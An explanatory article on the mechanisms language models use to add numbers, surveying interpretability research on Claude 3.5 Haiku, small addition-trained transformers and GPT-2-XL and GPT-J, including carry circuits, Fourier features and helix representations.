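# How language models add: a rough estimate, an exact last digit, and whether one traced sum represents the rest

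## How a rough estimate and a last digit fix a sum

When asked for 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 without writing out any steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found two computations running side by side. One estimates the sum's approximate size, and the other determines its last digit exactly. Together they give 95.

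A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs it to add. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025), a summary for general readers, mentions two methods one might expect the model to use. It could have memorised a huge table of sums, or it could carry out the column method taught at school. Running an approximate computation alongside an exact one differs from both. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such mechanisms in a network's internal activity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the addition of small numbers as a case study because it is among the simplest things that most language models and most adults do competently.

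### Tokens, layers and the running vector

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, so 36 becomes a 3 followed by a 6, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026). Newer Llama models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a single token for each number of one, two or three digits, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024).

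How a model splits numbers into tokens matters for addition because it writes its output one token at a time, from left to right. A model with a single token for 95 writes both digits at once, but a model that works digit by digit has to write the 9 before the 5. The school method works out the 5 first, because the 9 depends on whether that column produces a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces some of language models' addition errors to this mismatch in order.

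Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one long list of numbers for every token position. This running activation vector starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting representation and everything earlier layers have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to store different information in it without interference.

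A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information at a single position using many simple units called neurons. In the prompt "36+59=", the model predicts the answer from the vector at the equals sign. That vector initially contains no information about either operand (the numbers being added), so attention must first bring the operands there. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, observed both steps in Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. A few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) copy the operands and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network then raise the score of the right answer.

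### Features, circuits and interventions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore describe a network's activity using features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to an interpretable concept. In practice, a feature is often a learned unit that stands in for part of the network and responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as an operand ending in 6.

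A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. The definition is loose: in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use the word for any small subset that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They point out that the circuit researchers find depends on how they divide the model into parts, select connections and measure success.

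To find out whether a part matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation switches the part off, by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to a value from some other randomly chosen prompt. Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit gives a measure of the circuit's faithfulness, that is, how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. Nikankin and colleagues take the score that the model assigns to the correct answer, divide it by the highest score of any answer, and call the result N. Faithfulness is then

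F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing)),

where N(nothing) comes from a run with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than a model with everything switched off. Such numbers need some care. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, warn that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits, so two faithfulness scores from different papers may not be comparable.

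Activation patching is more specific than ablation because it replaces a component's activation with meaningful information. In an example from Nikankin and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as 21+17 and stores its activations, then runs it on 226−68 and overwrites the activation at one component with the stored one. If the probability of 158 drops and the probability of 38 rises, that component contributes to the answer. This tests whether the model can do without the component's original activation. The experimenter can also restore one correct activation during a run on the wrong prompt, which tests whether that component is enough to bring back the right answer.

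### Column addition as a formula

Write the two operands as 10a₁ + a₀ and 10b₁ + b₀, so that a₁ and b₁ are the tens digits and a₀ and b₀ the last digits. School addition starts on the right. If a₀ + b₀ is 10 or more, a carry of 1 passes to the tens column; otherwise the carry is 0. With c for the carry,

sum = 10(a₁ + b₁ + c) + ((a₀ + b₀) mod 10),

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, which for a whole number is its last digit. For 36+59 the last digits give 15, so the last digit of the sum is 5 and c = 1, and the tens column gives 3+5+1 = 9. For 36+52 the last digits give 8, c = 0, and the tens column gives 3+5 = 8, so the sum is 88.

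Adding longer numbers repeats the same step in each column. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write this step as (r + c) mod 10, where r is the raw sum of the digits in the column and c is the carry from the right. The raw sums are independent, so a network could compute them all at once. The carries link the columns. Adding 444 and 555 gives 999 with no carries, but when 445 and 555 are added to give 1000, the carry out of the last column causes a carry out of each column to its left.

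Unlike the other columns, the last column never receives a carry, so the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. A table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, covers every case.

### Choosing the nearest number with the right ending

If a system has the exact last digit of a sum and a rough estimate of its size, it can choose the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. For 36+59, suppose the estimate is 92. The last digit is 5, and the closest numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away. The system therefore chooses 95, the correct sum, without computing a carry.

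With whole numbers, the rule gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by at most 4. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so if the estimate misses the true sum by x, up to 10, the nearest wrong candidate is 10 − x away. The true sum is closer as long as x is less than 5. An error of exactly 5 gives a tie, and a somewhat larger one gives an answer that is wrong by 10 but still ends in the correct digit. For 36+59, every estimate from 91 to 99 works. For 36+52, where the last digit is 8, every estimate from 84 to 92 works. The two ranges overlap, so the same estimate of 92 yields 95 for the first sum and 88 for the second, even though only the first has a carry.

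This method still needs information about the carry, c. Suppose the estimate uses only the tens digits. Both sums then start from 30+50 = 80, and since the last digits can add anything from 0 to 18, the total is between 80 and 98. For 36+59, the last digit 5 leaves two candidates in that range, 85 and 95. For 36+52, the last digit 8 leaves 88 and 98. In each case, the lower candidate is the sum without a carry and the higher one is the sum with it, so the only missing information is c.

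Guessing does not get very far either. Six pairs of last digits produce a 5 without a carry (0+5, 1+4 and so on) and four produce it with one (6+9, 7+8 and their reversals). A system that knew only the tens digits and the final 5 would do best to answer 85, and it would get 36+59 wrong. The same policy picks 88 for 36+52 and gets it right, since 9+9 is the only pair that ends in 8 with a carry. Over all 100 pairs of last digits, the best such guess succeeds 75 times. (A final 9 is the one case without any doubt, because two digits can add up to 9 but never to 19.)

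So the estimate has to include some information about the last digits, but it can be coarse. Rounding each operand to the nearest ten is too coarse. It turns 36+59 into 40+60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Rounding each operand to the nearest multiple of five is always enough, because each is then off by at most 2 and their sum by at most 4. This gives 35+60 = 95 for the first sum and 35+50 = 85 for the second, where the nearest number ending in 8 is 88. The estimate still contains the information that column addition puts into a separate carry, because it reflects roughly where each operand lies within its ten.

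The margin stays the same as the numbers grow, so the rule becomes harder to satisfy. An error of 4 is about 4 per cent of 95 but only about 0.4 per cent of 950. If a system also knew the second-to-last digit of the sum, its estimate could be off by as much as 49, because numbers that share their last two digits are at least 100 apart.

### From arithmetic to an actual network

All of this is arithmetic, and it holds however language models add. Whether a given model adds this way is an empirical question, and the model's answers alone seldom settle it. For example, a model that outputs 85 for 36+59 may have followed the column method and lost the carry, or it may have combined a correct last digit with an estimate that was too low.

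An intervention could, in principle, distinguish column addition from choosing the number with the right last digit that is nearest to an estimate. While a model is adding 36 and 59, an experimenter would change its internal value for the answer's last digit from 5 to 8, without changing anything else. Column addition would keep the tens digit of 9 and give 98. A model that chose the number nearest to an estimate of 92 would give 88. With an estimate of 94 or more, it would also give 98, so the experiment is only informative if the experimenter knows the estimate.

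There are plausible alternatives to the two-part scheme. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that different groups of neurons handle different digits of the result, so that a model works out 347+231 as 3+2, 4+3 and 7+1 in parallel. No column in this example produces a carry. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found clusters of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that each compute a different repeating property of the sum, such as whether it is odd or even. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to represent carries explicitly when trained on multiplication in a suitable format.

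## Small transformers trained only on addition

Large pretrained models do so much besides arithmetic that the parts that add are hard to isolate. From 2023 on, several researchers therefore trained small transformers on arithmetic alone. Most of these models have only a few layers, so an experimenter can switch off each part in turn. The accurate models add column by column. They depend on certain parts only when a column receives a carry, so 36+59 requires parts that 36+52 does not.

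### A one-layer model and its sub-tasks

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token, and the model writes a six-digit answer from left to right, so 11111+22222 gives 033333. The model saw about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions in training, far too few for it to have memorised the answers.

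Quirke and Barez first asked what any correct method has to do, and arrived at a handful of sub-tasks:

- Base add: add the two digits of a column and keep the last digit of the result, so 7+8 gives 5.
- Make carry: determine whether the two digits add up to 10 or more.
- Make sum 9: determine whether they add up to exactly 9. Such a column produces no carry of its own, but it passes one on if it receives one.
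- Use carry: add the carry from the column on the right to the result of base add.
- Use sum 9: pass a carry on through a column that adds up to 9.

Base add is enough for both columns of 36+52, but 36+59 also requires making a carry in the last column and using it in the tens column.

Quirke and Barez tracked the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct digit a low probability, separately for each digit of the answer. Each digit had its own learning curve. The last digit, which needs only base add, quickly reached a low loss. For the middle digits, the loss fell sooner on questions that need only base add than on questions with a carry, as one would expect if the network learns the two sub-tasks separately. They call this learning "semi-independent". Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*,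 found the same order in another one-layer model for five-digit sums. That model learned the last digit first and base add before use carry, and its loss on carries that run through several columns stayed noisy.

Separate curves do not prove that the digits are learned separately. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer models to add four numbers of up to three digits each. These models learned the thousands digit first and worked down to the last digit, even when they had to write the answer in reverse. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed close to chance for hundreds of thousands of training steps. When the answers were correct but the training ignored errors in the thousands digit, the model still got the other three digits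 wrong about 90 per cent of the time, so the noise itself was not the cause.

Their explanation is that, with random operands, a single operand digit gives no information about the lower digits of the sum. Once the carry out of its column is known, it does give information about the sum digit in that column, so a model that already represents the carries into the higher columns can use this information to learn the lower digits. The order in which digits are learned clearly depends on the task, though this doesn't explain why two-operand models learn the last digit so early.

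To predict the thousands digit, for example, the one-layer model uses three heads. One reads the thousands column of the two operands and does the base add. Another determines whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9, or does neither. The third checks the tens column for a carry. Together, their results have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not test this directly. At the next step, each head reads one column further to the right.

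Ablation supports the split between the heads. On questions without a carry, the average loss was 0.05. When Quirke and Barez replaced the output of the base-add head with its average, the loss rose to 3.7, which is worse than guessing among the ten digits at random (about 2.3). When they did the same to either of the other two heads, it rose only to 0.08, so those heads contribute little to sums without a carry.

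### How a long carry defeats the one-layer model

Each answer digit in this model depends on only three columns. If sᵢ is the raw sum of the digits in column i, counted from the right, the method is

digit i = (sᵢ + c) mod 10, where c = 1 if sᵢ₋₁ ≥ 10, or if sᵢ₋₁ = 9 and sᵢ₋₂ ≥ 10, and c = 0 otherwise.

This copes with 45+55, where the carry from the last column passes through one column that adds up to 9. It cannot cope with a carry that passes through two or more. In 77778+22222, the last column makes a carry and the four columns to its left all add up to 9, so the carry should run all the way to the front. The formula gives:

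| Column | Raw sum | Carry the method adds | Digit it gives | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 8+2 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 7+2 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 7+2 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 7+2 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 7+2 = 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 099000 instead of 100000. For the thousands digit, the method finds a 9 in the hundreds column, then another in the tens column, and stops, so it misses the carry from the units column.

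Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis, then confirmed that the model had a low loss on sums like 45+55 and a high loss on sums like 445+555. A second one-layer model, with a different random starting point, a different optimiser and a plus sign in front of the answer, had the same gap. Long carries are rare, so the weakness has little effect on average accuracy. In later work with Clement Neo, Quirke and Barez found that the one-layer design made about 12,600 errors per million questions, an accuracy of almost 99 per cent.

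### Two layers: detecting a carry, then adding it

A second layer lets a network use what it has computed for one column when it processes another. Kruthoff (2024) studied this in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, using three-digit operands whose sum stays below 1000. Most of the models were encoders, in which every position can draw on every other and the network predicts all three answer digits at once. All six two-layer versions, each with a different random starting point, reached perfect accuracy, but the one-layer versions never did.

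Kruthoff plotted the activations for 20,000 sums along the directions in which they varied most. After the first layer, the sums fell into two groups for each column, depending on whether the column's digits added up to at least 10. Sums in which the digits added up to exactly 9 also had a distinct position, which is useful because 9 is the only total for which an incoming carry determines whether the column produces a carry. After the second layer's attention step, the sums were instead grouped by whether the column receives a carry. The last MLP layer then rearranged them by the digit to be written.

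In each model, one attention head in the second layer mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. When it was ablated, the models still made no errors in columns that should receive a carry. But in sums without any carry, the tens digit was correct in 31 per cent of cases and one too high in the other 69 per cent. So the head seems to be needed to stop the models from adding a carry where none is due.

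Ablating the last MLP layer had the opposite effect. The sum from Claude's trace, written as 036+059, belongs to the group in which only the last column reaches 10. In this group, the ablated models got the tens digit right in 10 per cent of cases and made it one too low in the other 90 per cent, so they would typically answer 85 for 36+59. For sums without a carry, such as 36+52, they still got the tens digit right in 95 per cent of cases. This pattern clearly indicates a lost carry rather than a low estimate of the sum.

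In one of the models, Kruthoff narrowed this down to about 86 of the 128 neurons in the last MLP layer. Switching them off abolished carrying but did not harm sums without a carry. With a larger MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, ablating the whole layer made most models worse at all kinds of sums, and only a selection of about 650 neurons was specific to carrying. In three-layer models, the decision about the carry appeared to be spread over heads in the second and third layers. Models that write their answer from left to right, as language models do, had the same general arrangement, and Kruthoff also found suggestive signs of it in three language models with seven billion parameters.

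The demonstration closest in size to 36+59 is in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which trains a four-layer model with one attention head per layer on two-digit addition. A penalty during training keeps the number of attention links small. In the examples the paper presents, each answer digit draws on the matching operand digits in the first layer, and the second layer computes the carry when there is one. Because the penalty pushes the network towards a simple solution, this is evidence that a transformer can add this way, but not that it would without the penalty.

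### Resolving the carry before writing the first digit

Long carries are harder for a language model that writes from left to right than for Kruthoff's encoders, which do not have to produce the leading digit first. Padded to six digits, 77778+22222 is 100000 and 77777+22222 is 099999. Changing one operand by 1 changes all six digits of the answer, so an exact model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit.

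Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, worked out how two-layer and three-layer models do this. Early versions of the paper covered a small set of models, and the current version covers 46, each trained on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 make fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they learned. Those 29 include 13 of the 16 addition-only models and handle numbers of up to 13 digits.

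The solution begins by sorting every column into one of three classes. A column that adds up to 10 or more makes a definite carry, one that adds up to 9 makes a possible carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less makes none. The model then resolves the possible carries. Writing rᵢ for the resolved carry out of column i,

rᵢ = 1 if sᵢ ≥ 10, or if sᵢ = 9 and rᵢ₋₁ = 1, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise,

digit i = (sᵢ + rᵢ₋₁) mod 10.

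There is no column to the right of the last one, so the carry into it is 0. The formula differs from the one-layer formula only in that rᵢ₋₂ = 1 replaces the condition sᵢ₋₂ ≥ 10, and rᵢ₋₂ can itself depend on any number of columns further right. For 77778+22222, the last column makes a definite carry. This turns the possible carry in the tens column into a definite one, and so on up to the front, where the leading digit becomes 1. For 77777+22222, all five columns add up to 9, so no possible carry becomes definite and the leading digit is 0.

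In the five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues describe in most detail, this work starts before the model has read all of the second operand. The model classifies the hundreds column as soon as it reads the second operand's hundreds digit, and the tens column one token later. At the equals sign, it combines all the columns and produces the leading digit. The last digit of the answer involves no carry, so the model only does a base add on the operands' last digits. The older one-layer model did not use anything it computed before the equals sign.

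Parts of a model can behave like these sub-tasks without the model relying on them, so Quirke and colleagues ran their closest tests on four models, for six and eight digits, with and without subtraction. They used activation patching to check whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. The results support the idea that a resolved carry reaches the last MLP layer at the position where the model writes the digit. This layer works like a switch. When they gradually moved its carry input from one state to the other, the output changed in a step.

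The carry often arrives by several routes, so ablating one head at a time can make each head look unimportant. The clearest numbers come from borrowing, the counterpart of carrying in subtraction. In a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, patching a group of heads in the last layer changed the answer digit every time, while a matched control patch never changed it. Patching any one of those heads alone had almost no effect. Quirke and colleagues show that the resolved carry arrives and that the network uses it, but not that any particular head picks out the column that decides it.

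They also tested whether the parts they had identified are enough on their own. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes, each an attention head or MLP layer at one token position, and disabled the others. This retained 0.94 of the model's accuracy, and 0.62 under a harsher form of ablation. A random set of 48 nodes retained none. It is therefore very unlikely that just any third of the network would have been enough, but the 0.62 figure suggests that the remaining nodes still contribute something.

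All the accurate models have the same basic circuit. For addition, they do a base add in each column, sort the columns into the three classes, resolve the carries and combine the result with the base add in the last layer. A node before the equals sign often contributes to several answer digits, while all the nodes at a given position after it contribute to a single digit.

The same sub-task can sit in different heads in different models, or be split between two heads. Some models also check whether a column makes a carry, although the three classes make this check redundant. Larger models have more duplicate routes, and the resolved carry appears later in them, with a lag of two tokens for five or six digits and three tokens for eight. Two models can therefore use the same method in different heads, so a map of one network may not apply to another.

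### A carry stored as an angle

A carry in addition is either 0 or 1, so a network can represent it with a two-way distinction. Multiplication is a harder test. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026), six-layer models with about 4.8 million parameters must multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps, and carries can be as large as 30.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the numbers were formatted. With a space between the digits, three models got 89, 80 and 78 per cent of products exactly right. The only model trained without spaces got 1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the token for a digit is normally used both to represent that digit and to predict the next one, and that a space in front of each digit gives the network a position it can use entirely for the prediction.

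*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports that the activations at these spaces form a ring. In the middle layers, a product's position on the ring depends on the carry into the next digit's column, so the network stores the carry as an angle. By the last layer, products are instead grouped by their answer digit.

Patching shows that the network uses this state. Suppose the digit products in a column add up to 23 and the incoming carry is 10, so the total is 33 and the digit is 3. Copying in the activation from another multiplication with the same column sum but a carry of 5 should change the total to 28 and the digit to 8. For the thousands column, patching just the space before the digit produced the expected digit in 46 per cent of cases after the third layer, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. Because the column sums match, the patched activation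 might contain either the carry itself or the total of column sum and carry. For some other middle columns, the transfer was only partial. There the network first assembles the carry at the space before the neighbouring digit and passes it on later.

This is the most explicit carry in any of these networks, and producing it required a suitable number format and training on problems with many carries. The researchers point out that pretrained language models never had to learn from numbers in such a format, so their result would still hold if those models lacked a similar mechanism.

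### Columns without an estimate of size

These models compute the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the operands alone, and each higher digit from its own column and a carry. No experiment found them making a rough estimate of the whole sum and combining it with the last digit.

Quirke and colleagues could have missed an estimate of the sum, because they searched their models for sub-tasks they had defined in advance and an estimate was not among them. The test with 48 nodes is better evidence against an estimate, since those nodes carry out column addition and were nearly enough by themselves under the milder ablation. However, it covers only one five-digit model.

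A few findings resemble a rough estimate of the sum. In some of Kruthoff's models, the activations for an answer digit form a pentagon. Each corner stands for two digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, and another direction separates the digits below 5 from the rest. This combines a remainder with a coarse indication of size, but for a single digit rather than the whole sum. In models for 10 to 13 digits, Quirke and colleagues found that the two states of the carry lie closer together than in smaller models. They suggest that the network may be compressing a code that weights columns by place value. Such a code would have something in common with an estimate of size, but the network would use it to determine a carry.

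The closest thing to a rough guess appears in subtraction. Some models that both add and subtract use the first digit of the first number to predict the sign of the answer, because the result is more likely to be positive if that digit is 8 or 9. This prediction is sometimes wrong, and Quirke and colleagues note that it makes a very low loss harder to reach.

The training of these models favours adding column by column. They receive each digit as a separate token, so attention only has to pair up the digits. A model with a single token for 36 must first work out that the number ends in 6. The small models also train only on exact arithmetic, often with deliberately difficult examples. Quirke and colleagues altered 60 per cent of their training questions to include more rare cases, especially columns that add up to 9, because ordinary random sums contain too few long carries.

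Models trained only on addition are specialized. Kruthoff's models, trained on three-digit numbers, got only 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums right. Adding 100 six-digit examples to the training data brought them close to perfect. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their circuits apply to large language models, and they cite Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude as evidence that those models add in a different, hybrid way.

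## Rough size and remainders in pretrained models

The first evidence that a pretrained model combines a rough size with exact remainders came from GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it for addition, which means they continued its training on addition problems alone. Each problem asks for the sum of two numbers up to 260 in one of five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93". GPT-2-XL has single tokens for numbers up to 520, so it can write each answer in one step. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered 99.74 per cent of the problems in a held-out test set.

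### A near miss, then the exact sum

Zhou and colleagues asked whether the model retrieves stored sums or calculates them. A language model turns its final running vector into a score, called a logit, for every token. The logit lens applies this step to the vector from an earlier layer, and the token with the highest score is what the model would answer if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum. A model that looked up a stored sum would more likely reach it in a single layer.

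Zhou and colleagues then computed the scores that each attention and MLP layer contributes on its own. For 15+93, MLP layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers. Attention layer 40 raises the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or by 10. Most MLP layers also raise the scores of numbers close to 108. They call it approximation when a layer raises the scores of numbers near the sum, and classification when it raises the scores of numbers with a particular remainder.

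### Scores as a sum of waves

A layer that raises every second or every tenth number produces a pattern that repeats along the number line. The Fourier transform, a standard mathematical tool, splits such a pattern into waves. Up to a constant, the score of a possible answer n is

score(n) = sum over T of A(T) · cos(2π(n − p(T)) / T),

where T is a wave's period (the distance between its peaks), A(T) is its height and p(T) is the position of one of its peaks. The possible periods are 520, 520/2, 520/3 and so on. Zhou and colleagues draw a line at the fiftieth wave, so periods up to about 10 count as high frequency and longer ones as low frequency. Among the short periods, those around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stand out in both kinds of layer. Only the MLP layers also have strong waves with long periods.

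For 15+93, the wave with period 2 peaks at 106, 108 and 110, the wave with period 5 at 103, 108 and 113, and the wave with period 10 at 98, 108 and 118. Periods 2 and 5 are enough to determine the last digit, because the even numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 are the ones ending in 8. The long waves are high near 108, which separates it from more distant numbers ending in 8. When Zhou and colleagues added only the five largest waves in the final scores, the sum peaked at 108.

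The model's answer can be right even when the long waves are inaccurate. With only the period-2 wave left in the layers' outputs, the model still got whether the sum was odd or even right 99.59 per cent of the time. With only the period-520 wave, it almost never gave the exact sum, but its answers clustered around it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of cases each wave has to distinguish, which is two for period 2 and would be 520 for period 520.

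Adding the waves has much the same effect as taking an estimate and choosing the nearest number with the right last digit, but the network needs no separate step for the choice. Adding them also makes some mistakes more likely than others. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 is still at more than 99 per cent of its height at 98 and 118, so it hardly helps to tell these three numbers apart, and waves with intermediate periods have to do that.

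### Removing the size or the remainder

To check that the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered either the long or the short periods out of the layers' outputs and otherwise changed the outputs as little as possible. Accuracy on the test set, which was 99.74 per cent without a filter, fell as follows:

| Layers filtered | Without long periods | Without short periods |
|---|---|---|
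| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

So the size comes mainly from the MLP layers and the remainders mainly from the attention layers. But the MLP layers also contribute remainders, which matter once the attention layers no longer supply them. Removing the short periods from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when attention is intact, but by about 51 points when the short periods have already been removed from the attention layers.

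The errors are more informative than the accuracies. Without long periods in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. A typical wrong answer to 15+93 would be 118. Without short periods in the attention layers, every error was smaller than 6, and a typical wrong answer would be 107. This pattern would be expected if the long periods supply the size and the short periods supply the last digit. The small errors also suggest that the estimate of size is about as precise as it needs to be, since the nearest-number rule tolerates an error of 4. But the remainders left in the MLP layers may have helped to keep the errors small.

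### What pretraining contributes

The same periods already appear in GPT-2-XL's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Zhou and colleagues also found them in the number embeddings of other pretrained models. When they trained a GPT-2-XL network from random starting values on the addition examples alone, it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy and developed no such waves in its embeddings or scores. All its answers were within 2 of the correct sum. It had apparently learned to estimate sums very well, but not to compute the remainders needed to correct small errors.

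GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 53.95 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the number embeddings from pretraining, kept them fixed, and again started all other parts from random values. The model reached 100 per cent in each of five runs, and learned faster. The embeddings clearly contain something that makes addition easy to learn, but the experiment doesn't isolate the waves from whatever else is in them.

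Fine-tuning does not seem to be necessary for the pattern. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and Microsoft's smaller Phi-2 had waves with similar periods when Zhou and colleagues put four solved examples in the prompt instead. Multiples of 10 made up 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors and 73 per cent of Phi-2's. They made up all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations are not public. Either a poor estimate or a lost carry could explain such errors, as with an answer of 85 for 36+59.

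### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested models with no extra training in arithmetic. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0. All three models represent each operand and answer in this range as a single token.

After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors that represent numbers vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also move roughly along a straight line as the number grows from 0 to 99, with a break at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the two patterns in a formula. For a number a, they compute nine quantities: a itself, and the pair

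cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single matrix, the same for all numbers, then converts these nine quantities into a prediction of the model's vector for a. One such pair places the numbers around a circle, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark keep the word helix for their version with four circles.

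They tested the formula by activation patching. While the model worked on a sum with a different first operand, they replaced its vector for that operand with the helix's prediction for a and measured how much the score of the answer to a+b rose. At the best layer, the score rose by 8.34 with the real vector for a and by 7.21 with the helix. It rose by 6.13 with a summary of the same size made from the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, and by 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so flexibility alone is unlikely to explain why the formula fits well.

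The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. But for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix, so the models' representations of numbers must contain something that the helix leaves out.

### Adding by turning a dial

If each circle is a dial, a model can add two numbers by turning the dial from the first number's position through the second number's angle. This is the "Clock" method, which researchers had earlier found in small networks that add with wraparound, like hours on a clock. For 36+59, the four dials give:

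| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | 36+59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the dial with ten positions, 6 + 9 = 15 is one full turn plus 5, so the dial shows only the 5 and loses the full turn, which is the carry. The dial with a hundred positions and the straight line still reflect the extra ten, so the model need not represent the carry as a separate quantity.

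In principle, the hundred-position dial alone gives the answer here, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so noise can shift its reading by several numbers. The positions on the ten-position dial are 36 degrees apart, so the same noise may not change the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J could add using size alone. They fitted a straight line that accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in its number vectors, then added numbers by their positions on that line. For sums below 100, this method got fewer than 20 per cent right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

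GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, it adds in these steps:

1. It represents each operand as a helix at that operand's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

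The main evidence is another patching test, in which the nine-quantity helix of the sum could replace the model's own vector at the last position. In some layers, the helix did better than a summary with 27 directions. The outputs of MLP layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the sum's helix and influence the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLP layers affect the answer's score more directly. About 1 per cent of neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80 per cent of the prompts when the rest stayed at their average activation. Replacing these neurons' inputs with wave formulas preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

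The turning itself is missing from this evidence. A network could produce it with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They show that the operands' helices go in and the sum's helix comes out. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the sum's helix has a weaker effect on the answer. They suspect that Llama also uses other methods, partly because Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in a closely related model that follow different patterns from those in GPT-J.

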